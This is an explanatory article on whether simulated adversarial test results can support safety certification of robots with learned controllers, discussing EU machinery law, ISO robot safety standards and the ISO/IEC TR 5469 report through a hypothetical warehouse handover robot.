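# Can simulated adversarial tests count toward certifying robots with learned controllers?

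## What is being certified and what the test evidence is

Before a manufacturer may sell a robot that works near people, someone has to show that it meets safety requirements. For decades, engineers programmed these robots' movements line by line. A growing number of robots instead run a learned controller, which is software trained from data to choose the robot's movements, either by imitating recorded demonstrations or by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward). Researchers test many of these controllers in simulation, increasingly with algorithms that search for situations in which the robot fails. Engineers can use the results to improve the robot, but whether the results may also count toward certifying it is a separate question, and a pressing one for industry. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of large learned robot models,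 finds that the literature consistently treats safety as a requirement for industrial deployment, and that several works also require conformity with standards.

### A robot that hands parts to people

One hypothetical example is a wheeled robot that drives through a warehouse, picks up parts with its arm and hands them to workers. A learned controller, which roboticists call the arm's policy, moves the arm. A separate safety monitor, which is not learned, slows or stops the robot when people come close.

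The robot is hypothetical, but its components exist. *Toward Human-Robot Teaming* (2025) describes a handover policy, trained in simulation and then tried on hardware, that predicts at each step how to move the gripper and whether to close it. That policy takes objects from a person, whereas the warehouse robot hands objects to one. For the monitor, *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) describes a typical industrial arrangement in which the robot drops to half speed when a person enters an outer zone and stops when the person enters an inner one. Stopping is a sound response for a wheeled robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls the standards for fixed arms and wheeled platforms mature but finds a gap for two-legged robots, for which stopping is itself a hazard.

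The arm policy still matters even with the monitor. A robot that stopped for every hand within reach could never hand anything over, so in the last part of each handover the arm moves slowly right beside a person, and the learned controller determines where it goes.

The target for this robot is at most 1 hazardous contact per 100,000 handovers. A contact is hazardous if its force exceeds the limit for the part of the body the robot touches. The target is illustrative and doesn't come from a standard. For comparison, *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites one failure per 10,000 items as a threshold for deploying manipulation robots widely.

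In a variant of the case, the same robot, with the same hardware and arm policy, works in a shop open to the public. This changes its operating domain (the stated conditions in which it is meant to work) and its operational distribution (how often each situation in that domain occurs in real use). Children may never grab at the gripper in the warehouse but may do so every day in the shop.

### Why nobody can check the controller by reading it

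The monitor's rule fits in a sentence, and an assessor can read the code that implements it. The arm policy's code mostly multiplies and adds a very large number of numerical weights. The arm's response when a worker's sleeve covers the part depends on the values of those weights, and no line of code specifies it. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about vision-language-action models, which are learned controllers that turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movement commands. Training data largely determine how these models behave, and no dataset covers every scene, object and instruction that the robot will meet.

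This fits poorly with European Union law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines source code as installed software written so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". If authorities need the source code or programming logic in the technical file to check compliance, manufacturers must provide it on a reasoned request. The maker of the handover robot could provide every file without helping the authority understand when the arm pushes.

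Mathematical proof is of little help for now. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, notes that neural network policies are difficult to verify formally and that the available proof tools scale badly. In practice, people use testing and simulation, which the report says provide no formal guarantee and often lack a good measure of how much the tests have covered.

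### One adversarial test loop

"Adversarial" describes how the tests are chosen and doesn't imply a malicious attacker. A scenario generator, the algorithm that proposes the simulated situations, might begin with an ordinary handover in which the worker stands in front of the robot, holds out a hand and takes the part. The simulator runs this scenario with the controller driving the simulated arm, and a scoring rule rates how dangerous the run was. The generator then changes something, such as the worker's walking speed or the moment the worker looks away, and keeps adjusting the scenario in whatever direction raises the score. Synthetic adversarial test evidence consists of the results of such runs, in which an algorithm chose the simulated scenarios because they were likely to make the controller fail.

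What the search finds depends largely on how it scores each run. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, built a loop of this kind around a simulated worker, a robot arm and a mobile robot. Their algorithm varies the order of the worker's steps and how the worker carries them out. Even a toy workflow of six steps, each one of four possible actions, allows 512,000 behaviours when walking speed and two placement coordinates have five settings each, so the search needs guidance. The score stays at zero while the robot moves slower than a threshold, typically 250 millimetres per second. Above that speed, it rises as the gap between robot and worker closes. Once they touch, the score becomes one plus the ratio of the contact force to the limit for that part of the body, so any contact outranks any near miss.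 The score for the whole run is the highest score reached during it.

Huck and colleagues assume that the robot always reacts the same way to the same worker behaviour, because industrial robots are usually pre-programmed. That assumption is much harder to defend for a learned controller. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) ran a test loop on four vision-language-action models and repeated each campaign ten times, because both the models and the search for test scenarios involve chance. In each scenario, the arm has to pick up one of seven objects placed somewhere on a simulated table. After each run, the program retrains a small statistical model on all the outcomes so far. One of their methods then takes a fresh batch of random scenarios, keeps those that the statistical model predicts will end in failure, and picks the one least like the scenarios already tried.

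With that method, GR00T-N1.6, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, failed to grasp and lift the object in 65.3% of scenes, compared with 35.6% of scenes drawn at random. No one is near the table in these scenes, so the figures don't measure contact with people. To produce evidence about the handover robot, a tester would have to add a person to the scene and replace the pass-or-fail result with a danger score like that of Huck and colleagues.

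### What "certified" can mean

*Conformity assessment*, a page by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. ISO publishes standards but does not certify anything itself. Engineers and buyers use the word "certification" more loosely, and so confuse acts that require quite different evidence.

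Often the manufacturer does the attesting, and the technical term for this is a declaration. Electropedia, an online dictionary of electrotechnical terms, advises against the popular term "self-certification" in its entry for *first-party attestation* because it invites confusion with the work of certification bodies. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, prescribes the manufacturer's own internal control for all machinery outside two special lists. A manufacturer who draws up the declaration takes on responsibility for compliance.

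One of those lists requires an independent assessor, known as a notified body, to take part. The list has six categories, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). Two concern machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensures safety functions. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure meant to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. A protective stop is an example, and in the warehouse robot it belongs to the non-learned monitor. On a first reading, this keeps the robot off the list, but that reading may not hold. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and Intertek (2025), a testing company, says it is unclear whether the term covers models that stop learning before deployment.

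Conformity with a voluntary standard, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots, is a separate claim that either the manufacturer or an outside body can make. Standards acquire legal weight in the EU when the Commission lists them as harmonised. For machinery on the second special list, the manufacturer may do without a notified body only by following harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover all the relevant requirements. As of April 2026 the Commission had not yet listed any harmonised standards under the new Regulation, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission. Outside these routes, a certificate shows only conformity with the document it names. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page that reproduces the wording of ISO/IEC 17000:2020, adds that a statement of conformity does not by itself give a contractual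 or legal guarantee.

The EU's AI Act does not currently add another layer of requirements directly to machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that an amending package took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk regime in May 2026. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead.

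### Meeting a list and arguing a case

Whoever does the attesting can reach a decision in two ways. One is to check the robot against a list of requirements. For example, a clause might require a protective stop to reach a certain performance level, which is the grade from a to e that ISO 13849-1 gives to the reliability of a safety function. The manufacturer calculates and tests, the assessor compares the result with the clause, and two competent assessors should agree. This method works well when the people who wrote the list foresaw the hazard, but it gives an assessor very little guidance when the hazard is that a learned policy controlling a robot arm misjudges a half-turned worker.

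The other way is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, takes this approach. The developer states a claim, such as one about the handover robot's contact rate, and has to explain why the evidence is enough to believe it. The reviewer looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The two ways can be combined, since a safety case can cite conformity with a list as evidence. Under a list, adversarial test results count only where a clause allows for them. In a safety case, the developer can always include them but must say which claim they support, and most of the difficulties arise at that step.

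### What a test result is evidence of

The same pile of simulated runs can be offered in support of very different claims.

| Claim | In the warehouse | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures exist | The arm can press a part into the hand of a worker who is slow to take it | One run that also happens on the real robot |
| A known failure has been fixed | After retraining, the arm backs off in that situation | Repeated runs of that scenario and of close variations on it |
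| Failures occur this often in use | At most 1 hazardous contact per 100,000 handovers | Runs weighted by how often each situation arises in real use |

Testing specialists already distinguish the first row from the last. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates falsification, the search for any failure, from estimating the probability of failure. It places a third problem, finding the most likely failure, between the two.

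An adversarial search is designed to disprove safety claims. A single credible run in which the arm crushes a finger disproves the claim that it never does so. A search that finds no such run is much weaker evidence for the claim, because it may have missed the conditions in which the arm would crush a finger.

Showing that a fix worked requires test results from before and after it. Liao and colleagues select scenes that the model's training data cover poorly, and the model fails 92.33% of the resulting tests in simulation. A second program then works out corrected movements for the failed runs, and the team retrains the model on those. They report that the overall success rate rose by 49.25% in simulation and by 57.50% on real hardware. These results are encouraging for an engineer, but an assessor also has to consider that retraining alters weights on which all of the controller's behaviour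 depends. Success in scenes that used to cause failures does not show that the controller still works elsewhere. Scenes used in the retraining can also no longer serve as an independent test.

A target like 1 in 100,000 requires a claim about frequency, which is the kind of claim a search supports least. GR00T-N1.6's failure rate rose by almost 30 percentage points between the two campaigns because an algorithm chose the scenes, even though the model and the simulator were the same. Even the lower figure is not a rate for any actual workplace, since it describes seven objects scattered at random over a table. He and colleagues define the remaining risk as the failure rate averaged over scenarios as they really occur, so it depends on both the robot and its surroundings. Moving the handover robot from the warehouse to the shop can therefore change the rate even if the controller stays the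 same. But a failure that testers found for the warehouse is still a failure in the shop if the same situation can arise there.

The alternative is to count failures on real robots, but this becomes very expensive when failures are rare. A thousand staged handovers would most likely pass without a hazardous contact even if the robot's rate of such contacts were ten times its target. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that showing a fatality rate comparable to human drivers' would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, that a software change can require new evidence, and that road tests expose other people to the failures testers are looking for. Kanwal and colleagues give similar reasons for testing robot arms in simulation: cost, the labour of resetting the scene, risk and hardware limits.

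Simulation makes rare situations easy to create and repeat, but what happens in it can differ from what happens in the corresponding real test, a difference Lambertenghi and colleagues call the reality gap. This gap can hide real failures or produce false ones. A simulated worker whose hand never slips will hide the failures that slipping causes, while a simulated gripper with too little friction will drop parts that the real one would hold.

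## What ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 ask for

ISO sorts robots that work near people largely by who those people are. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, which operate around adult workers in places closed to the public. ISO 13482 covers service robots, which may operate near people of any age or ability. The handover robot therefore falls under ISO 10218 in the warehouse and ISO 13482 in the shop.

ISO 10218 has two parts, both revised in 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* treats the robot as an incomplete machine, consisting of an arm and its control system without an assigned task. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* covers the finished application, which adds the gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding equipment. The risk depends on all of these. Part 2's introduction contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of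 paper tissues, which is large but harmless. Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. A tester who simulates only the bare arm therefore leaves out much of what Part 2 covers.

ISO 10218 covers only some of the warehouse robot's hazards. Part 1 counts warehousing as an industrial environment and includes arms fixed to mobile platforms, but it excludes hazards from the platform's mobility. A separate standard, ISO 3691-4, covers driverless industrial trucks. A simulated run in which the arm strikes a wrist may therefore fall under a different standard from one in which the wheels run over a foot, and the manufacturer has to sort the results by standard before using them.

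### Design first, warnings last

Both standards build on ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery. The manufacturer defines the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards and estimates the risk of each. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it in a fixed order. Design changes, such as a lighter arm or a rounded gripper, come first because they reduce the hazard itself and don't depend on a device working or a worker remembering a warning. Safeguards come next, such as a scanner that triggers a stop. Warnings, instructions and other information for use come last and address the remaining risk.

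ISO 12100 is too general to settle conformity by itself. According to a UK government notice (2026), such a standard supplies basic concepts and design principles but does not give a full presumption of conformity. ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 supply the detail for particular kinds of robot, and they take precedence where they differ from the general standards. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of ISO 13482, arranges many of its clauses in the same order. Most hazards have subclauses on inherently safe design, safeguarding and information for use, usually followed by one on verification and validation.

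If a simulated search shows the arm pinning a worker's hand against a shelf, the manufacturer would first consider moving the handover point away from the shelf, then adding a force limit that stops the arm, and only then a warning. Retraining the arm policy has no obvious place in this sequence. Like moving the handover point, it changes the design, but an assessor can measure the new distance to the shelf and has no comparable way to confirm that the retrained policy will never pin a hand.

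### How reliable a safety function must be

ISO 13849-1 rates the reliability of safeguards that depend on a control system. Its performance levels (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest), reflect the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, which is one that leaves the safeguard unable to protect anyone. PL d means a rate from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Even at the weaker end, a dangerous failure would occur about once in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous operation. Engineers calculate the rate from component failure data. They also have to consider whether a second channel can take over, how many faults the system detects by itself, and how the developers produced the software.

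The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d, with a specified fault-tolerant structure, for safety functions in general. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the 2025 edition largely replaces this rule with a separate default level for each function.

| Safety function | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
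| Emergency stop | All hazardous machine functions cease | PL c |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that the protective devices control cease | PL d |
| Enabling function | A protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | The robot stays within a set speed of at most 250 millimetres per second | PL d |

A designer may depart from a default level after a more comprehensive risk assessment, which also requires more documentation. Part 2's table of contents marks the annex on safety function performance, which contains the full list, as normative, so a designer should treat it as binding. The article describes this annex as informative, which would make it guidance. Part 1 also creates a class for very weak robots that, on a reasonable assessment, pose no significant hazard. Their safety functions usually need only PL b.

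These levels can't be compared directly with the target for the handover robot, because the two count different events. If the robot completes 60 handovers an hour, a protective stop at PL d fails dangerously less than once in 60 million handovers, while the target allows one hazardous contact in 100,000. PL d limits how often the stop breaks down. It does not show whether the stop triggers early enough, whether the force threshold suits a face as well as a forearm, or how often the arm policy does something that calls for a stop. The policy can also press a part into someone's hand while every component works, and a failure rate calculated from component data does not capture that kind of error.

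### Keeping a distance and limiting force

For robots that share space with people, both parts of ISO 10218 have clauses on speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, and hand-guided control, in which a person steers the arm directly.

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is no longer moving dangerously by the time a person reaches it. The two zones around the warehouse robot, one for half speed and one for a stop, are a simple version. The separation distance has to cover how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes, how far the robot travels in that time, and an allowance for measurement error. For example, a worker might walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second. If the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds, the worker covers 0.8 metres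 and the arm 0.3 metres, so the robot has to begin its stop at least 1.1 metres away, before any allowance for error. A faster arm needs more room, so the monitor must either cap the speed that the arm policy can command or assume the highest speed the arm can reach.

During handover, the distance between robot and worker is intentionally zero, so separation can no longer protect the worker. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but keeps the force and pressure of the contact below set limits. According to IBF Solutions, Part 2 distinguishes contacts that clamp a body part, so the person can't move away, from contacts that only push it. Force limits usually matter for broad contact surfaces, and pressure limits for sharp-edged ones.

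A cap on speed can limit the force of a brief collision whatever the arm policy does. In a simple model, the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness *k* between two bodies whose combined effective mass is *m*. If they meet at speed *v*, all the energy of their relative motion goes into the spring at the moment of greatest compression:

½*mv*² = *F*²/2*k*, and so *F* = *v*√(*mk*)

For a free hand, with an illustrative mass of 0.57 kilograms and stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 52 newtons at 0.25 metres per second and about 207 newtons at 1 metre per second. The formula does not cover a clamped hand, because the motors keep pushing after the impact, so that case also needs a limit on the motors' force.

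Pressure is harder to control from outside the policy. A push of 50 newtons produces 5 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of 10 square centimetres, but 100 through an edge of half a square centimetre. The arm policy determines which side of the part faces the worker's palm, and a monitor that measures only speed and force can't distinguish the two cases. A search for failures can distinguish them if the simulator models the shape of the part and the score includes pressure.

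### What ISO 10218 contains on simulation and learning

Clause 6 of Part 1, on verification and validation, takes up less than a page. Annex G, on the means of verifying and validating the design and the risk reduction measures, runs to 19 pages, and Annex H, its counterpart in Part 2, runs to 35. ISO's free preview gives only the titles of these annexes, so it doesn't show whether simulation is among the listed means. Before citing Annex G in support of simulated tests, a manufacturer has to check the full text, which ISO sells.

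Both annexes are informative, so they give guidance and set no requirements of their own. Even if Annex G lists simulation, an assessor can still ask whether a particular simulator is accurate enough for its purpose, and leaving simulation off the list would not by itself rule it out.

The preview of Part 1, which includes the table of contents, the scope, the opening definitions and the list of other standards that Part 1 makes binding by reference, does not mention machine learning. The foreword's list of main changes covers cybersecurity, the new robot classes and clearer requirements for functional safety, among other things, but not learning. No clause has a heading on machine learning, though the body could still mention it in passing. A learned controller does not take a robot out of scope. Part 1 defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm with several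 possible uses and at least three axes, and the handover robot's arm fits that definition however its developers produced the software.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both 2025 parts of ISO 10218 to the European Union's list of harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation is about to replace. Since the decision took effect on 7 September 2026, authorities presume that a robot built to these standards meets the legal safety requirements the standards cover. The same decision repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, when the Regulation takes over, so the presumption under the Directive lasts about four and a half months. For a handover robot sold in spring 2027, conformity with ISO 10218 would still be useful evidence, but it would create a presumption only if the Commission had listed the standard again under the Regulation.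 Under either law, conformity creates no presumption about how a learned policy behaves if the standard has no requirement on it.

### Autonomous decisions in ISO 13482

ISO 13482 comes closer to covering the arm policy. The ISO (2014) edition has a clause headed "Hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". In its consumer guide to the standard, BSI, the British standards body, includes such decisions among the hazards that manufacturers should assess, along with navigation errors and falling over. A policy that lets go of a part before the customer has hold of it makes an incorrect decision in the ordinary sense, even though nothing has broken.

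The corresponding clause in the 2024 draft, 4.12, has the shorter heading "Autonomous decisions and actions". Its subclauses cover safe design, safeguarding, information for use, and verification and validation in about two pages. The draft's public preview ends before the clause's text, and the new heading alone does not show that the requirements have changed.

More is public about how to test compliance with the 2014 edition. ISO (2020) published a companion technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1, which has a clause on testing the reliability of autonomous decisions. According to ISO's summary, the manufacturer uses a risk assessment to choose the tests and their parameters, and tests outside the report may be acceptable if that assessment supports them. In the public material on either standard, this is the clearest basis for using simulated adversarial tests as evidence. The maker of the shop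 robot could argue that staged trials with children grabbing at the gripper would be dangerous and that simulated trials cover many more ways of grabbing.

Such an argument has limits. A technical report offers guidance, so an assessor need not accept the manufacturer's choice of test. The word "reliability" also suggests a claim about how often failures occur, which an adversarial search supports poorly. A second companion report, ISO/TR 23482-2, may help with the reasoning around the test. According to ISO's description, it gives guidance on how autonomy affects risk assessment and works through examples that include high-risk and low-risk robots.

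Moving the robot to the shop also affects the monitor. The 2024 draft refers to ISO 13855, which covers where to place safeguards based on how fast parts of the body approach. A footnote requires anyone who uses its figures to consider whether they suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. A stopping distance that protects a walking adult may be too short for a running child, so the manufacturer can't reuse the monitor's warehouse settings without checking them. The draft also applies to robots with several intended uses if one of them falls within its scope, so a manufacturer who sells one model for both places should plan for both standards.

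ISO registered the final draft of the revised standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, for formal approval in July 2025. The draft was still in the approval phase in June 2026, so the 2014 edition was still current then. A manufacturer can use the draft to prepare for the next edition but can't use it to claim conformity with a published standard.

ISO is also working on requirements that industrial and service robots have in common. The working draft of ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, excludes industrial robots that ISO 10218 covers and service robots that ISO 13482 covers, so as drafted it would not remove the divide between the warehouse and the shop. It would help mainly with robots that fit neither standard.

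### What a simulated result is useful for

In the warehouse robot, the arm policy replaces a conventional robot's task program, while the monitor performs the safety functions by checking speed, distance and force. This division holds only if the two are independent. The policy must not be able to change the monitor's limits, and the monitor must not rely on the policy's perception. If the neural network that locates the worker's hand also gave the monitor the distance to the worker, a single error could make both fail.

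When the policy is outside the safety functions, simulated failures are easiest to use in the risk assessment. Part 1 covers intended use and specified kinds of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A search may find a case that nobody thought of during planning, such as a worker who reaches under the part to read its label just as the arm lowers it. The case is valuable even if the simulated force is somewhat wrong, because the team can examine it by hand or stage it with a dummy. The score that Huck and colleagues used suits this purpose well because it already compares contact force with the limit for the part of the body. Such a result also creates work for the manufacturer, which can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a plausible hazard once it is in the manufacturer's own test log.

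Simulated results can also change the estimate of a risk. In the 2024 draft of ISO 13482, the section on the required performance of the control system has headings on severity, probability of occurrence and the possibility of avoiding harm. If the arm traps a hand in an adversarial run where the team had expected only a glancing touch, the harm may be more severe and the worker has less chance to avoid it, so a safety function may need a higher performance level. The share of adversarial runs that ended badly should not go into the estimate of probability.

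The results are equally useful for improving the design, and for this purpose the standards require little of the simulator. An engineer who sees the arm presenting parts edge first can add a padded holder, restrict the gripper's orientation with ordinary code or retrain the policy. If the real robot doesn't fail the way the simulated one did, it has some padding it didn't need. An assessor can inspect the holder and read the code, so both are easier to defend than retraining alone.

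Verification is the most demanding use, because the result has to support a claim that a protective measure works. Part 2 has separate headings for verifying and validating protective devices, the parameter settings of safety functions and the biomechanical limits on contact. A search could contribute if it ran the policy and the monitor together and looked for movements that take contact above a limit while the monitor is active. A confirmed case would show that a threshold is wrong or that the robot stops too late. If the search found none, a force measurement on the real robot would still be more direct evidence. The search may be most useful for choosing which situations to measure, because a simulator can try a million contacts and a laboratory can stage perhaps fifty.

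### Whether the monitor makes the policy's errors harmless

Some engineers would conclude that the arm policy needs no certification evidence at all. If the monitor is independent, reaches PL d and keeps every contact below the limits, the policy can at worst waste time or nudge someone harmlessly. A conventional task program can also have a bug that sends the arm to the wrong shelf, and the safety functions are meant to keep such a mistake from injuring anyone. These engineers would use adversarial tests to improve the product and reduce unnecessary stops, but would base certification on the monitor.

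This argument is strong for the warehouse robot. Assessors have established methods for judging a monitor, but no comparably mature ones for judging a learned policy. The manufacturer can also retrain the policy without reopening the whole assessment, as long as the monitor's assumptions about speed, reach and load still hold. Relying on the monitor is enough for hazards that consist of the arm moving too fast or pushing too hard, if the limits and the sensing are right. A later section sets out the full safety argument around a monitor.

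The argument is weaker for hazards that remain after the robot has stopped. Suppose the arm policy opens the gripper before the worker has hold of a 4-kilogram casting, one metre above the floor. The casting lands 0.45 seconds later at 4.4 metres per second, with about 39 joules of energy, which is enough to injure a foot. A protective stop halts the arm but not the falling casting. The standards recognise a version of this hazard: IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition calls for a safety function for normal stops, such as those at the end of a shift, and gives not releasing the load unintentionally as an example of a safe stop. But that concerns loads released when the robot stops, whereas in the handover the policy commanded the gripper to open at the wrong moment.

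Keeping the gripper closed whenever the robot stops prevents some of these drops, but if the gripper has closed on a finger, the finger stays trapped. An arm that halts while pinning a hand against a shelf also keeps the hand trapped. The designer has to decide in advance what the gripper and the arm do after a stop, and the safer choice depends on what was happening just before. In *Physical AI Safety* (2026), an article for the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal similarly says that automation teams should define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's permission to act triggers the right response.

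Stopping a robot can itself cause harm. A wheeled robot that brakes hard with its arm extended and a heavy part in its gripper may tip over. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has separate headings for instability during travel, while carrying loads and in a collision, and another for stability control. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the committee draft of ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, such as those that balance on two legs. Cutting the power to such a robot may make it fall on a nearby worker.

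No published ISO standard was written for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial settings. The draft of the new standard was at the consultation stage in mid-2026, and a second part on integrating the robots into applications is to follow. A European version is also planned, according to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found recent work on control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls, but found that adaptation of the key safety standards was lagging.

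How a search scores its runs determines whether it finds any of these hazards. Huck and colleagues base their score on contact force between the arm and a person. Such a score would not count the casting landing on a foot unless the tester also included contact with objects. Kanwal and colleagues counted failures to grasp and lift an object, but with nobody near the table. For the handover robot, the score would need to cover what falls and whom it hits, and the simulator would have to model grip and friction well enough for simulated drops to be evidence about real ones.

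The manufacturer can often remove the problem by design, for example by limiting the robot to light parts or placing a tray under the handover point. Another option is a non-learned interlock that keeps the gripper closed until a sensor registers that the worker is pulling on the part. The assessor could treat this interlock like any other safety function, and the adversarial search would test whether something else can make it release the part, perhaps a sleeve that catches on the part and pulls. But if the parts must be heavy and no simple sensor can distinguish a firm grasp from a snagged sleeve, the worker's safety depends on the policy opening the gripper at the right moment. The assessor then needs evidence about the policy's behaviour, and the policy may itself be performing a safety function, which EU machinery law treats differently.

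## When the learned part performs a safety function

Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor gets its distance readings from a laser scanner, and the manufacturer wants to replace the scanner with cameras and a neural network trained to recognise people. The reason is mostly commercial, because a scanner that only measures distance stops the robot for every passing trolley, and a person detector wouldn't. But the protective stop would then depend on the network. If the network didn't recognise a worker crouching behind a pallet, the monitor would get no signal and the robot would keep moving, even though no component had broken.

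Ståhl and Romani, who set out the European Trade Union Confederation's position, describe a similar failure in an imagined forklift. Its AI braking system does not recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, but the driver brakes in time, which cannot happen with the handover robot because it has no driver.

### Why a performance level does not cover a missed person

Functional safety, the discipline of making safety functions work when needed, deals mainly with two kinds of failure. Hardware wears out or breaks at random, at rates engineers can calculate from component data. Systematic failures come from mistakes in design or development, such as a wrong threshold in the code, and recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers cannot look up a rate for such mistakes, so the standards instead require them to write a specification, trace each piece of code back to it,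 and review and test the result.

A failure to detect a worker resembles a systematic failure, but the usual methods for controlling systematic failures are hard to apply to a learned network. The most detailed guidance on the problem is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) known as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to TR 5469, the training data take the place of a specification, so an assessor can't trace a requirement such as "detect crouching workers" to any part of the network. Corrections can also interfere with one another. If engineers add images of crouching workers to the training data, the network may get worse at recognising workers who carry boxes. Ordinary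 code can be tested efficiently because its structure roughly matches the structure of the problem, but a network mostly lacks that match.

The camera and computer could meet the failure rate for PL d while the network running on them missed someone every week, because the hardware calculation doesn't count missed people. If workers approach the robot 60 times an hour and the detector misses 1 approach in 10,000, there are 0.006 misses an hour, or about one for each week of continuous operation. PL d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so if misses counted as dangerous failures, the detector would have to miss fewer than 1 approach in 60 million. Most misses would injure nobody, because the arm would be elsewhere or moving slowly.

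TR 5469 acknowledges that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It does not set grades of its own. Nemko, a certification company, notes that the report also doesn't map AI to safety integrity levels, the IEC's counterpart to performance levels.

### Sorting AI by its role and by how well existing methods fit

TR 5469 instead gives an example of a classification with two axes. One axis, the usage level, describes the AI's role in relation to the safety function.

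| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the handover robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions possible | The person detector that triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A network that reports when a camera lens is dirty |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A learned scenario generator that tests the monitor |
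| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The arm policy |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so well that it has no effect | A voice assistant on its own computer |

The arm policy belongs at level C even when the monitor is fully independent. An example of level C in TR 5469 is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a clumsy policy makes the monitor stop the robot more often. Level D would apply only if the policy's movements had no effect on the monitor's work, which is hard to imagine for software that moves the arm.

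The other axis is the technology class. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review entirely under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are only partly sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. Class III covers AI for which no such methods are known. A product can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that run the detector's network may fall into Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

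The detector has a route to acceptance if it is Class II, but not if it is Class III. At level A1, a Class II detector needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which the developer has to assemble. For Class III, TR 5469 says that nobody knew of an adequate set of methods when it was published. No measurement determines a network's class. Instead, the developer chooses properties the detector should have, such as stable results in changing light, selects methods to achieve them and sets acceptance criteria, as part of an overall argument that the risk is acceptable. If the assessor accepts that argument, the detector is in effect Class II.

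The report covers AI only in safeguards and in their development. It has no method for AI used in inherently safe design, so it doesn't help a manufacturer who wants credit for making the arm policy gentler through retraining.

### Where simulated tests fit

TR 5469 is clearer about the role of simulation than the public parts of ISO 10218 are. It describes virtual testing as an effective and objective way to demonstrate performance, in which testers run a curated set of stress-test scenarios during qualification and certification. A simulator also records exactly where each worker was, which avoids the mistakes people make when labelling real footage.

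The criteria for test data start from the hazard analysis. The data should cover every hazardous scenario the analysts found, and all reasonable variations of it, with enough examples and enough diversity. The results should also stay stable when an image changes in a way a person would consider irrelevant. Adversarial search is particularly well suited to testing this, because it can find, for example, a worker whom the detector recognises in a grey jacket but misses in a brown one. TR 5469 lists generating adversarial examples as one way to look for such instability. Its methods for choosing simulated tests include sampling edge cases that stress the system and sampling from a profile of actual use.

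TR 5469 allows testers to include rare but serious events more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. But it also bases any statistical statement about errors on the assumption that the test data resemble what the detector will encounter in service. A test set that overrepresents crouching workers doesn't meet that assumption, so the detector's error rate on it can't be taken as the error rate in service.

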